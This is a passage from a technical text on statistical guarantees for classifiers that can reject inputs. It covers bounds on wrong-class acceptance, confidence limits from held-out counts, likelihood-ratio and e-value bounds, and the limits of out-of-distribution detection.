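A low miss rate does not keep β_jk low. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives* (2022) points out that a set with the promised coverage can still contain many wrong labels if the scores cannot rule them out, so it limits them separately. Guan and Tibshirani minimise the average number of wrong labels, which corresponds to the sum in the bound. For the handwritten digits, they instead report how often at least one wrong class accepts the input, which corresponds to the middle term and cannot exceed 1.

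### Counting acceptances in held-out data

The designer can estimate each β_jk from the calibration set by counting the examples of class j, out of n_j, that another class k accepts. These examples can be reused because τ_k depends only on the examples of class k. They are therefore new data for the region A_k, and if they are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution with n_j trials and probability β_jk. This doesn't hold if the designer pooled the scores of several classes to set the thresholds, or when counting how many of its own examples a class accepts, since those examples set its threshold.

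If class k accepts c of the n_j examples, the exact upper limit on β_jk at confidence 1 − δ is the value p that solves

P(Binomial(n_j, p) ≤ c) = δ.

If β_jk were above this limit, the probability of seeing this few acceptances would be less than δ. The next table shows the limits for three classes with means at 0, 2 and 6 and 300 examples each. The counts are expected numbers of acceptances, rounded to whole numbers. The percentages are the upper limits, and the 95% confidence applies to each one separately.

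| Inputs from | Accepted by class 1 | Accepted by class 2 | Accepted by class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 (mean 0) | – | 145 (53%) | 0 (1.0%) |
| Class 2 (mean 2) | 145 (53%) | – | 6 (3.9%) |
| Class 3 (mean 6) | 0 (1.0%) | 6 (3.9%) | – |

The table shows which pairs of classes have the highest rates of wrong acceptance. To reduce the entry for class-2 inputs accepted by class 1, the designer has to tighten the threshold of class 1, which also makes class 1 reject more of its own inputs. The designer can also limit these errors during training. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (2021) lets the designer cap the probability of labelling a class-k input as class r, separately for chosen pairs, and minimises a weighted sum of the errors under those caps.

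For zero acceptances, the solution to the equation is 1 − δ^(1/n). Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, compares this with the "rule of three", which approximates the 95% limit by 3/n. With 10 trials, the exact limit is 26% and the rule gives 30%, but the rule is accurate enough from about 30 trials. With 300 trials, both give about 1.0%. For 99% confidence, the approximation is 4.6/n.

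Each of these limits has a 5% chance of being wrong. Ten classes have 90 ordered pairs, and by the union bound, setting δ = 0.05/90 for each pair makes all 90 limits hold together with 95% confidence. Zero acceptances in 300 then give a limit of 2.5% instead of 1.0%. Restoring the 1.0% limit takes 746 examples per class.

Adding up such limits gives a much looser bound on e_j than counting the inputs that at least one wrong class accepts. If none of the nine wrong classes accepts any of the 300 class-j examples, the nine limits add up to 22%. The single count, zero in 300, limits the probability that at least one wrong class accepts a class-j input to 1.0%, or to 1.8% if the limits for all ten classes must hold together. The table is still useful for finding the pairs of classes that overlap.

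Under the single-acceptance rule, counting wrong assignments would be even more direct. But this requires examples not used for calibration, because whether a class-j input gets a wrong label also depends on τ_j, which was set using class j's calibration examples.

All these limits assume independent examples, so repeated photographs of the same person make both them and the calibrated thresholds less reliable. In the worst case, all photographs of a person pass or fail together. Three hundred photographs of 30 people then count as only 30 independent trials, and zero acceptances give a limit of 9.5% instead of 1.0%. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a guide to testing systems that recognise people by face, fingerprint or voice, recommends estimating the uncertainty from the differences between people, or resampling people with all their attempts instead of single attempts.

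For pairs with a substantial overlap, the guide also gives a "rule of 30", under which an observed error rate is within 30% of the true rate, with 90% confidence, once the test has produced 30 errors. For example, 30 acceptances among 3,000 class-j inputs put β_jk between 0.7% and 1.3%. Iyer adds that a tester should choose the sample size in advance, based on the expected error rate, because testing until 30 errors occur makes the sample size random.

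### How the sum grows with the number of classes

If every wrong class accepts an input with probability 0.1%, the sum is 0.9% for ten classes and 99.9% for a thousand. Even if the acceptances were independent, 63% of inputs would be accepted by at least one of the 999 wrong classes. To keep the sum at 5% with a thousand classes, the average β_jk has to be about 0.005%. Showing by counting that one pair's rate is that low takes about 60,000 examples with no acceptances.

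The sum has a simple relation to the size of the accepted sets. For inputs of class j,

Σ β_jk = (average number of classes that accept the input) − (1 − m_j).

In the ImageNet experiment of Ding and colleagues, an average of 4.2 classes accepted each input when each class had its own threshold, set from about 75 examples. The correct class accounts for about 0.9 of these acceptances, so other classes account for about 3.3. Because 3.3 is greater than 1, it gives no useful bound on a probability, but the miss rate still limits the error under the single-acceptance rule to about 10%.

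*Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the same growth in face recognition. Many systems search a database of N people by comparing the new face with each of them. If each comparison produces a false match with probability f, the search produces at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N·f when N·f is small. When f differs between demographic groups, the approximation becomes a sum over groups of each group's false match rate times its number of members in the database. Similarly, adding a hundred classes that look nothing like class j barely changes its sum, but adding five that closely resemble it can change the sum a lot.

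NIST also notes that a significant minority of search algorithms don't follow this formula. Some stabilise the high end of the scores between different people, so that the false positive rate stays constant as the database grows. Thresholds on the label probability have a similar effect in a classifier. If class k accepts an input only when p(k|x) is at least 0.2, at most five classes can accept the same input, however many classes there are.

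### A bound from the volume of the acceptance region

Showing by counting that β_jk is very small requires a very large sample. An alternative is to calculate it, as chemists have done for SIMCA (soft independent modelling by class analogy), a method that classifies samples by their measurements and builds a separate model for each class. *On the type II error in SIMCA method* (Pomerantsev and Rodionova, 2014) proposes a theoretical calculation of how often a class model accepts samples from other classes, which users can compare with the observed rate.

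When the score is the negative logarithm of a density, the threshold itself limits the size of the acceptance region. Let S_k = −log q_k, where q_k is non-negative and integrates to one. Inside A_k the score is at most τ_k, so q_k is at least e^(−τ_k). The integral of q_k over A_k cannot exceed one, hence

1 ≥ ∫ q_k(x) dx over A_k ≥ e^(−τ_k) · volume(A_k), so volume(A_k) ≤ e^(τ_k).

If the density of class j never exceeds M, then

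β_jk ≤ M · volume(A_k) ≤ M · e^(τ_k).

The density q_k only has to integrate to one, even if it describes class k incorrectly. A kernel density or a normalizing flow meets this requirement by construction, unlike a raw logit.

In the running example, τ_k is 2.84, so the region is at most e^2.84 = 17.1 units long. Its actual length is 3.92. The density of class 1 peaks at M = 0.399, so the bound is 0.399 × 17.1 = 6.8, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Even the true length gives 0.399 × 3.92 = 1.56. The bound is this high because class 1 is as concentrated as class 2, and the bound has to allow for its peak lying inside the region. If class 1 had a standard deviation of 100, M would be 0.00399 and the bound would fall to 6.8%.

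In high dimensions the bound can go from useless to excellent with a small change in the other class. Let class k be standard normal in 100 dimensions, with a threshold that keeps 95% of its inputs, and let class j be normal with standard deviation s in every direction:

| Standard deviation s of class j | Bound M · e^(τ_k) |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10²⁷ |
| 1.8 | 30 |
| 2 | 0.08% |

This is because M shrinks by a factor of s¹⁰⁰. If both classes have the same centre, the actual acceptance rate at s = 1.8 is below one in ten million, so the bound is far too high just before it becomes useful.

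Small numerical errors can distort the bound just as much. If an approximation makes the score of a CIFAR-10 image too low by 0.01 for each of its 3,072 pixel values, the total error is about 31, and the calculated bound is too low by a factor of about 20 trillion. M is also hard to establish for images and may not be finite. For example, if every image of class j has the same black border, the class occupies a thin slice of the space of all images, and its density has no upper limit.

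### A bound from the likelihood ratio

The volume bound uses almost no information about class j. If the densities of both classes are available, the designer can let class k accept only inputs that are much more probable under k than under j. Write p_k(x) for p(x|k), and let class k accept x only if log(p_k(x)/p_j(x)) ≥ t. For inputs of class j, the average of the ratio is

E_j[p_k/p_j] = ∫ p_j(x) · p_k(x)/p_j(x) dx ≤ 1,

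because p_j cancels and p_k integrates to one. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 reaches the value c with probability at most 1/c. With c = e^t, this gives

β_jk ≤ P_j(log(p_k/p_j) ≥ t) ≤ e^(−t).

An e-value for a hypothesis is a non-negative statistic whose average is at most one when the hypothesis is true. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) develops a general theory of tests based on e-values. Here the hypothesis is that x comes from class j, and class k accepts x only if the evidence against that hypothesis is strong enough.

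With the means at 0 and 4, the log-ratio is 4x − 8. To keep 95% of its own inputs, class 2 has to accept everything above 2.355, where the log-ratio is 1.42. The bound is e^(−1.42), or 24%, but the true rate is only 0.93%. The table repeats the calculation for other distances, with a 5% miss rate throughout:

| Means | Threshold t | Bound e^(−t) | True β_12, ratio region | True β_12, within 1.96 of the mean |
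|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | −1.29 | above 100% | 36% | 48% |
| 0 and 4 | 1.42 | 24% | 0.93% | 2.1% |
| 0 and 6 | 8.13 | 0.03% | 0.0007% | 0.003% |

Markov's inequality is loose here because most inputs in the region have a ratio far above the threshold. It would be exact if, for example, class k always produced the same input and class j produced that input 5% of the time. The ratio at that input would be 20, and class j would reach it with probability exactly 1/20. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) notes that the rule does not seem improvable in general without knowing more about the statistic's distribution.

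For well-separated classes, even the loose bound is far lower than any limit a tester could establish by counting accepted inputs. To show with 95% confidence that class 2 accepts at most 0.03% of class-1 inputs, a tester would need about 10,000 class-1 inputs, none of which class 2 accepts. The likelihood-ratio bound also scales better to many classes. If class k accepts only when the log-ratio against every other class is at least t, the cross-class acceptance rates sum to at most (K − 1)e^(−t). Keeping this sum at or below 5% requires t = 5.2 for ten classes and t = 9.9 for a thousand. These thresholds also determine the miss rates, which may be very high for similar classes.

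Polson and Zantedeschi (2026), in *E-Values, Bayes Risk, Dual Role of Markov's Inequality*, stress that the ratio p_k/p_j averages one under class j, while the inverse ratio averages one under class k. Applying the same inequality to the inverse ratio therefore limits how often class k misses its own inputs, instead of how often it accepts class-j inputs. With the means at 0 and 4, a threshold of t = 3 guarantees that class 2 accepts at most 5% of class-1 inputs. The true rate is 0.3%, but class 2 then misses 11% of its own inputs. A threshold of t = −3 guarantees a miss rate of at most 5%. The true miss rate is 0.3%, but class 2 then accepts 11% of class-1 inputs.

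### When the densities are only estimates

In practice the designer has estimates q_k and q_j instead of the true densities. An error in q_k doesn't affect the bound, because any q_k that integrates to one gives E_j[q_k/p_j] ≤ 1. A poor q_k only raises the miss rate. An error in q_j can invalidate the bound, because p_j no longer cancels in the expectation. If q_j ≥ e^(−ε) p_j everywhere, the bound becomes e^(ε − t), but the designer rarely knows ε.

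The main danger is that the density estimate misses part of class j, which can make the calculated bound far too low. Suppose the means are at 0 and 6, and 1% of class-1 inputs belong to a subgroup that looks just like class 2 but is missing from the estimated density of class 1. The calculated bound is 0.03%, but class 2 accepts 95% of the subgroup, so the true β_12 is about 0.95%, some thirty times the bound. In a sample of 300 held-out class-1 inputs, class 2 would accept at least one member of the subgroup 94% of the time. Counting acceptances gives a looser bound than the calculation, but it does not depend on the density model being right.

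A designer can also correct the ratio with the calibration set. Let r(x) be q_k(x)/q_j(x) or any other positive function fixed in advance. The corrected ratio is r(x) divided by the average of r over x and the n_j calibration examples of class j. If x comes from class j, all n_j + 1 values are exchangeable, so the corrected ratio has mean exactly one and Markov's inequality applies again. Ramdas and Wang include a statistic of this type, the soft-rank e-value, among their basic examples. The corrected ratio cannot exceed n_j + 1, so with 300 examples the lowest possible bound is 1/301, or 0.33%. Like the average rule for miss rates, the bound holds on average over calibration sets, not for each one.

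### A floor that no score can beat

Some classes are so similar that no choice of score can make β_jk small. The total variation distance TV(P_j, P_k) measures how different two classes' distributions are by the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same region. It equals half the integral of |p_j − p_k|, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same inputs.

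The floor follows directly from this definition. Class k accepts its own inputs with probability 1 − m_k and inputs of class j with probability β_jk. These are the probabilities of the same region A_k under P_k and P_j, so they differ by at most TV(P_j, P_k), and

β_jk ≥ 1 − m_k − TV(P_j, P_k).

With the means at 0 and 2, the total variation distance is 68.3%. If class 2 misses 5% of its own inputs, it must accept at least 95% − 68.3% ≈ 27% of class-1 inputs. The best test, which uses the likelihood ratio, accepts 36%, and the region within 1.96 of class 2's mean accepts 48%. The best test accepts more than the lower bound because the two distributions differ most on the region above 1, where the miss rate is 15.9% instead of 5%. At that miss rate, the lower bound and the best test's acceptance rate are both 15.9%. With the means at 0 and 4, the distance is 95.4%, so the lower bound at a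 5% miss rate is negative and doesn't restrict the acceptance rate.

The floor also limits how many inputs the single-acceptance rule can label. Class 1 refuses only 5% of its own inputs, so if class 2 accepts at least 27% of them, both classes must accept at least 22% of them, and the system rejects those. The one-sided regions, the best for this pair, produce conflicts on 31%. According to Kalan and colleagues, controlling both errors at once requires abstention, since without it reducing one error increases the other.

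With more than two classes, the best ratio against one rival is usually not the best against another, so the designer has to compromise. The label probability is again the best basis for that compromise. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) prove this for any sample size in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*. They show that a conformal predictor with the score 1/p(k|x) gives the most efficient sets on average among all methods valid for exchangeable data. The result covers the overall miss rate, without a separate limit for each class, and requires the true label probabilities.

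A large β_jk often comes from a poor score rather than the floor. In Guan and Tibshirani's ten-dimensional simulation, the total variation distance between the two known classes is at least 92%, so the floor at a 5% miss rate is at most 3%. With the plain density score, class 1 still accepted about half of the class-2 inputs.

For real data, the designer usually can't tell how high the floor is. *An Upper Bound for the Distribution Overlap Index and Its Applications* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to calculate an upper limit on the overlap of two distributions from samples alone, where overlap is one minus the total variation distance. The limit is based on the distance between the two means and on how often each class falls inside certain regions. In the running example with means at 0 and 2, centring the coordinates between the classes and cutting the inputs off five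 units from the centre gives a limit of 80%, although the true overlap is 32%. Even a tight upper limit wouldn't establish a floor, which requires a lower limit on the overlap. A region that separates the samples well proves that the overlap is small, but the overlap may also be small when no such region has been found.

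## Inputs that belong to no known class

The miss rates and cross-class acceptances do not bound the risk from outliers, which are inputs that belong to no known class, because a designer measures those rates on known-class inputs and outliers can lie anywhere. Let ρ be the probability that the system assigns an outlier to a known class. Bounding ρ requires information about the outliers, such as how concentrated they can be, which inputs the system will receive in use, or what share of those inputs are outliers.

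### Why thresholds on known classes cannot bound ρ

Let Q be the distribution of the outliers. The argument that gave a floor on β_jk also applies to the region where the system assigns some class, with Q in place of P_j:

ρ ≥ P_k(the system assigns x to some class) − TV(Q, P_k).

If Q is close to P_k, the system labels outliers about as often as it labels inputs of class k. In the running example with means at 0 and 4, the system assigns 97.1% of class-1 inputs to one of the two classes. An unknown class with mean 0.1 and variance 1 has a total variation distance of 4.0% from class 1, so ρ is at least 93.1%. The actual value of ρ is 97.5%. Stricter thresholds would reduce ρ, but they would reject almost the same share of class 1 as of the unknown class.

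This is true of any score, including one based on the exact densities of the known classes. A system could keep ρ below 5% for every possible Q only by rejecting every input, because Q could be concentrated on any input that the system accepts.

A measured value of ρ therefore describes only the outliers in the test. *AP-OOD* (2026) tests a detector for text summarisation models on four collections of outlier texts. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the known texts, the detector accepted 29.6%, 28.2%, 3.2% and 4.1% of the outlier texts, so the average of 16% is far from the rate for any one collection.

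### What a learner can achieve from known inputs alone

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* whether an algorithm could learn to reject outliers when trained only on known examples. They call detection learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the algorithm's error approaches that of the best rule in a given family. The same algorithm must do this for every allowed pair of known and outlier distributions, at a rate that does not depend on the pair.

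They prove that this is impossible if all pairs are allowed, except for trivial families of rules. Overlap is one obstacle. Let u be the share of outliers among the inputs. The error of any fixed rule is

(1 − u) · (error on known inputs) + u · (error on outliers),

which is a straight line in u. An algorithm that sees only known examples cannot adapt its rule to u, so its error must follow such a line. The lowest possible error usually follows a curve. Suppose the known inputs have mean 0, the outliers have mean 2, and both have variance 1. With no outliers, accepting everything gives an error of zero. With only outliers, rejecting everything does. With equal shares, even the best rule is wrong on 15.9% of inputs. No straight line can match all three values, so the algorithm fails even if it knows exactly what the outliers look like.

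Removing the overlap does not solve the problem. Fang and colleagues prove that neural networks, and rules that threshold their softmax confidence, can learn to detect non-overlapping outliers only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. If the known images can form any subset of these, an image that differs slightly from every training example may be an outlier, so the theorem is of little practical help.

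Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, separate two meanings of success. An algorithm may need a number of examples that depends on the unknown distribution but still reach the desired error eventually, or one sample size may be enough for all allowed distributions. Their results are less pessimistic:

| Assumption about known inputs and outliers | Succeeds eventually | One sample size is enough |
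|---|---|---|
| They occupy separate regions | No | No |
| A fixed minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited diameter |
| Separate regions, and one of the two densities changes at a limited rate | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited diameter |
| Separate regions, and the known region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the known inputs have a density | Yes | No |

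In the first row, they disprove a conjecture of Fang and colleagues by showing that even eventual success is not guaranteed when known inputs and outliers occupy separate regions. They also assume that the algorithm knows the share of outliers in advance, which can sometimes make detection learnable even when known inputs and outliers overlap.

Their procedure considers every pair of distributions that could have produced the training examples and accepts an input only if it cannot be an outlier under any of them. If outliers are always more than a distance τ from the known region, the procedure accepts everything within τ of a training example. It then never accepts an outlier, but it rejects known inputs until the examples are dense enough. Suppose the known inputs are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and τ is 0.1. Each example covers a ball of volume about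 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so accepting 95% of known inputs requires at least 3.7 billion examples.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data have favourable properties such as this separation. That is plausible for outliers that differ greatly from the known classes. Fang and colleagues also find that detection is learnable when a fixed distance separates outliers from the known classes, but they leave open the theory of outliers that resemble known inputs.

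### A limit on how concentrated the outliers are

A designer who cannot say where the outliers lie may still be willing to assume that they are not too concentrated. Let b(x) be the density of a known background distribution, such as a broad collection of photographs, and suppose the outlier density is never more than M times b(x). Summing over the region where the system assigns a class gives

ρ ≤ M · (share of background inputs that the system assigns to a class).

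The designer can estimate the share on the right by running the system on background inputs. The thresholds also limit it without any test. If the score is S_k(x) = −log(q_k(x)/b(x)), where q_k is any density that integrates to one, then b(x) is at most e^(τ_k) · q_k(x) everywhere in A_k. Class k therefore accepts at most a share e^(τ_k) of the background, and

ρ ≤ M · Σ e^(τ_k).

With a uniform background, this is the volume bound from the previous section.

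In the running example, the means are at 0 and 4, and the two acceptance regions have a total length of 7.84. If the background is uniform from −50 to 50, the system labels 7.84% of background inputs. If the outlier density is also at most three times the background density, ρ is at most 23.5%. The thresholds alone give a bound of 103%, which is useless because ρ cannot exceed 100%.

The assumption about M is demanding for natural images. If an unknown class makes up one in 10,000 background photographs, its density is at least 10,000 times the background density somewhere. To guarantee that ρ is at most 5% for such a class, the system may label at most one in 200,000 background photographs. Confirming this with 95% confidence requires testing about 600,000 background photographs and finding that the system labels none of them.

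Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, build the background into the classifier's confidence. Their model treats the label of a background input as uniformly random over the K classes. Let R(x) be the density of known inputs at x divided by the background density at x. With equal weights for the two, the reported probability of class y is

p(y|x) = (R(x) · p(y|x, known) + 1/K) / (R(x) + 1),

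where p(y|x, known) is the ordinary softmax probability. Since the softmax probability cannot exceed 1, the confidence is at most (R + 1/K)/(R + 1). With ten classes and a density ratio of 0.01, this is 0.11/1.01, or 10.9%, no matter how confident the ordinary classifier is. The correction never changes which class comes first.

The following table gives the limit for other density ratios with ten classes:

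| Density ratio R | Highest possible confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 91.8% |
| 17 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.1% |

Meinke and Hein estimate both densities with mixtures of normal distributions. They prove that if every background component is wider than every known component, confidence falls to 1/K as an input moves away from the training data. In the running example with means 0 and 2, adding a background with mean 1 and standard deviation 10 lowers confidence at x = 10 from 99.999998% to 50%.

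The model also bounds ρ. The system labels an input with at least 95% confidence only if the density ratio is at least 17. The average ratio under the background distribution is one, so by Markov's inequality at most 1/17 of background inputs, or 5.9%, can reach that confidence. For outliers whose density is at most M times the background density, ρ is at most M times 5.9%. Like the likelihood-ratio bound, this bound requires the correct background density but holds even if the density of known inputs is poorly estimated.

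The guarantee is strongest for inputs far from the training data. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, acknowledge that mixtures of normal distributions are too simple for complex image tasks and give no guarantee for inputs close to the known data. They replace the two densities with a network that estimates the probability p(known|x) that an input is a known one instead of a background one. The confidence is then at most

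(K − 1)/K · p(known|x) + 1/K.

This network can learn finer distinctions than the mixtures, but it learns them from the background images that the designer supplies.

A designer can generate outliers instead of collecting them. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) start from the average feature vector of a class and move in directions in which the known features vary little. They stop where the score lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the calibration scores, so a 5% threshold narrowly rejects the synthetic outliers. They train the network to separate these points from the known inputs. This improved detection of outliers from the same general domain as the known classes, such as unfamiliar animal breeds.

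Karzanov and Detyniecki note that calibrated thresholds control how many known inputs the system rejects but can miss many outliers, because some outliers look too much like known inputs. They train with synthetic outliers to reduce these misses, but this does not bound ρ, since real outliers may not resemble the synthetic ones. The training uses calibration examples, so they keep a second calibration set for the final thresholds.

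### When the designer can predict the inputs in use

Sometimes the designer knows or can predict the distribution of all inputs in use, p_test, as well as the training distribution, p_train. The system can then reject inputs that are much more common in use than in training. Let c(x) ≥ 0 be the unknown loss from using the classifier's answer at x, scaled so that its average over p_train is at most 1. Let π(x) be the probability that the system uses the answer instead of rejecting x. The designer wants the average loss from using the answers to stay below a limit d for every such c.

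This holds exactly when p_test(x) · π(x) ≤ d · p_train(x) for every x:

1. If the condition holds, the average cost in use is Σ p_test(x) π(x) c(x) ≤ d · Σ p_train(x) c(x) ≤ d.
2. If it fails at some x, a classifier could have all its cost at that input, with c(x) = 1/p_train(x). The average cost in training would be 1, but the average cost in use would exceed d.

The system accepts as many inputs as the condition allows if it uses the answer with probability

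π(x) = min(1, d · p_train(x)/p_test(x)).

If each rejection costs r, the expected total cost is at most

d + r · Σ max(0, p_test(x) − d · p_train(x)).

The designer chooses d to minimise this sum. A larger d allows more costly errors but reduces the number of rejections.

Suppose rare inputs make up 0.1% of the training distribution but 10% of the inputs in use. The classifier is wrong on all of them and right on everything else. Its error is 0.1% on the training distribution and would be 10% in use without rejection. With d = 1, the system labels every common input but only 1% of the rare inputs, since 0.1%/10% = 1%. The error in use is then 10% × 1% = 0.1%, the same as on the training distribution, and the system rejects 9.9% of the inputs.

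The main weakness is that the designer must predict p_test. If the designer expects rare inputs to make up only 1% of the inputs in use, the system labels 10% of those rare inputs. If they actually make up 10%, the error rises to 1%, ten times the limit. If each input includes a timestamp, the system has the opposite problem and rejects almost everything, because every input in use is later than all the training inputs. The rule also uses some answers at random for inputs that there is good reason to reject, which is hard to defend if a single error could do great harm.

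The proof also assumes that a given answer at x has the same loss in training and in use. This is reasonable if the right label depends only on x. However, an input from an unknown class can look exactly like an input from class 1, and then the answer "class 1" is right in training but wrong in use. The method can reject outliers in regions with little training data, but it has no guarantee for outliers that resemble known inputs.

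Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, obtain a similar guarantee for two classes without knowing either distribution. Their algorithm receives n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs. It considers every labelling rule in a chosen family that agrees with the training labels, and it chooses the rejections that minimise the largest loss any of these rules could imply. If a mistake costs 1, a rejection costs r, and the family has VC dimension v, the expected loss is at most

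r · TV(p_train, p_test) + 2v · log₂(3n)/n.

With v = 10, n = 10,000, a rejection cost of 0.2 and a total variation distance of 10%, the limit is 2% + 3% = 5%. They also prove a version for any d of at least 1, in which the rejection term is the same sum as above but the second term is d times as large.

This guarantee requires the true labelling rule to belong to the chosen family and to give every test input a correct label. Inputs of no known class violate that requirement. Suppose two known classes lie on a line and the family contains all rules that put class 1 to the left of a cut-off and class 2 to the right. Every cut-off that fits the training data puts a point far to the right in class 2, so the algorithm does not reject the point, even if it belongs to neither class.

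### Estimating ρ from unlabelled inputs

A sample of unlabelled inputs from actual use can reveal how often the system accepts outliers, if the designer also knows the outlier share u. The share of all inputs that the system labels is

(1 − u) · (share of known inputs labelled) + u · ρ.

The designer can use the unlabelled sample to measure the share of all inputs that the system labels, and labelled data to measure that share for known inputs, then solve for ρ, the share of outliers that the system labels. Suppose the system labels 95% of known inputs and 87% of all inputs, and 10% of all inputs are outliers. Then ρ = (87% − 0.9 × 95%)/10% = 15%.

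Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*, use this subtraction to set a single threshold on an anomaly score:

1. Compute the scores of a clean sample, which contains only known classes, and of an unlabelled sample with a share u of outliers.
2. For each possible threshold, calculate ρ by the subtraction above.
3. Choose the highest threshold for which the calculated ρ is at most a target q.

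The result is noisy because the subtraction divides small differences by u. In the example, measuring 88% instead of 87% would raise the calculated ρ from 15% to 25%. Liu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true ρ is at most q + ε if each sample contains more than

½ · ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − u)/u)²

inputs. For ε = 5% and δ = 5%, each sample needs about 7,900 inputs if half of the unlabelled inputs are outliers, 315,000 if a tenth are, and 35 million if one in a hundred is. Their simulations show that these requirements are fairly loose, but small samples with few outliers did often miss the target.

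The guarantee holds for any score, but a poor score makes the system reject many known inputs. With a target of detecting 95% of outliers, the system rejected between 0.06% and 85.05% of known inputs on six public data sets, depending on the data and the share of outliers. The rejection rate for known inputs was also higher on a task with 200 known and 800 unknown image classes than on handwritten digits.

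An upper limit on u is enough for the guarantee, provided that outliers tend to score higher than known inputs. But a loose limit can cause many more known inputs to be rejected. When Liu and colleagues overestimated u by at most one percentage point, the share of known inputs rejected rose by as much as 24.6 points, while the share of outliers detected rose by at most 4.7 points.

The designer has to get this upper limit from outside the data. If 20% of the inputs are outliers, the same scores could come from a sample with 40% outliers, half of which score exactly like known inputs. No number of unlabelled inputs can rule this out. Several methods estimate the smallest share of outliers consistent with the data, and Liu and colleagues found that these estimates give usable thresholds in some cases. But the estimates are only lower limits on u, so they give no guarantee unless the designer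 assumes that outliers are sufficiently distinct from known inputs.

Future outliers must also come from the same distribution as those in the unlabelled sample. Their share of inputs can change after the system sets the threshold, since ρ depends only on that distribution.

Guan and Tibshirani state the assumption about distinctness explicitly. For each known class, their method, which accompanies BCOPS, finds a region that contains most of the class and is assumed to contain no outliers. The number of unlabelled inputs in each region gives one equation per class. Solving the equations gives the proportion of each known class among the inputs in use, and the remaining inputs are outliers. The method also allows the proportions of the known classes to change after training.

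The next step is to count the inputs whose accepted set is empty. Suppose 1,000 inputs include 100 outliers, and known inputs get an empty set 5% of the time. If 120 inputs get an empty set, about 45 are known inputs and 75 are outliers, so the system detects 75% of the outliers. Under the single-acceptance rule, ρ is at most 25%, and lower if more than one class accepts any of the remaining 25 outliers.

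If the assumption fails, the estimate can be much too high. Suppose 40 of the 100 outliers look exactly like class 1, and the system gives an empty set to 80% of the other 60. The method counts the 40 lookalikes as known inputs and estimates that the system detects 80% of the outliers. The true figure is 50%, because the system detects 48 of the other 60 but only 2 of the 40 lookalikes.

Guan and Tibshirani tested BCOPS on computer network connections. About 3.5% of the test connections were types of attack that did not appear in training. They estimated that BCOPS could assign an empty set to 95% of these attacks with a target miss rate of 0.05%. On handwritten digits, the estimated detection rates for unfamiliar digits were reasonably close to the actual rates.

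### Error among accepted inputs when some are outliers

Outliers affect the error among accepted inputs even when they are rare. Let e be the share of known inputs that the system labels wrongly and a the share that it labels at all. With a share u of outliers, the error becomes

((1 − u) · e + u · ρ) / ((1 − u) · a + u · ρ).

Suppose the system labels 90% of known inputs and gets 2% of all known inputs wrong. Without outliers, 2.2% of its labels are wrong. If a tenth of the inputs are outliers and ρ is 30%, known inputs contribute 1.8 wrong labels per 100 inputs and outliers contribute 3. The system assigns 84 labels in total, so 5.7% of its labels are wrong. The table shows other cases:

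| Share of outliers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 30% | ρ = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 26.7% | 53.7% |

The last column gives a bound that holds for any ρ. A designer who is confident that at most 1% of inputs are outliers can limit the error to 3.3%, even if every outlier looks exactly like a known input. If outliers could make up half of the inputs, the designer also needs a good bound on ρ.

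Reducing both kinds of error requires a rule that combines doubt about the label with evidence that the input is foreign. With the three costs from *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, comparing the expected costs of accepting and rejecting a given input x gives the best rule. The system should accept x if

c_wrong · (1 − p(k|x)) + c_outlier · u/(1 − u) · p_out(x)/p_in(x) ≤ c_reject,

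where k is the most probable class, and p_in and p_out are the densities of known inputs and outliers.

The two terms must be added, so separate limits on each are not optimal. Suppose mislabelling a known input or accepting an outlier incurs a loss of 10, rejecting a known input incurs a loss of 1, and a tenth of the inputs are outliers. An input with a label probability of 92% and no sign of being an outlier has an expected loss of 0.8 if accepted, so the system should accept it. The same is true of an input with a certain label and a density ratio p_out/p_in of 0.72. But an input with a label probability of 92% and a density ratio of 0.72 has an expected loss of 1.6, so the system should reject it. Separate limits that accept the first two inputs would accept this one too.

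A threshold on the confidence of Meinke and Hein's model is a rule of this combined form. If the model's weights match the true outlier share, requiring a confidence of at least t is equivalent to setting c_reject/c_wrong to 1 − t and c_outlier/c_wrong to t − 1/K. With ten classes and a threshold of 95%, accepting an outlier therefore gets 0.85 times the weight of mislabelling a known input. If accepting an outlier is worse than that, the designer should weight the two terms separately. In either case, the rule is optimal only if the designer knows the outlier density, and an error in that density shifts the decisions.

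### Whether a classifier asks the right question

Li and colleagues object that a classifier is trained to distinguish known classes, not to detect inputs that belong to none of them. Their objection also applies to scores based on the classifier's features. The network learns only the features that help separate the known classes, so an outlier that differs in other ways can have features typical of a known class.

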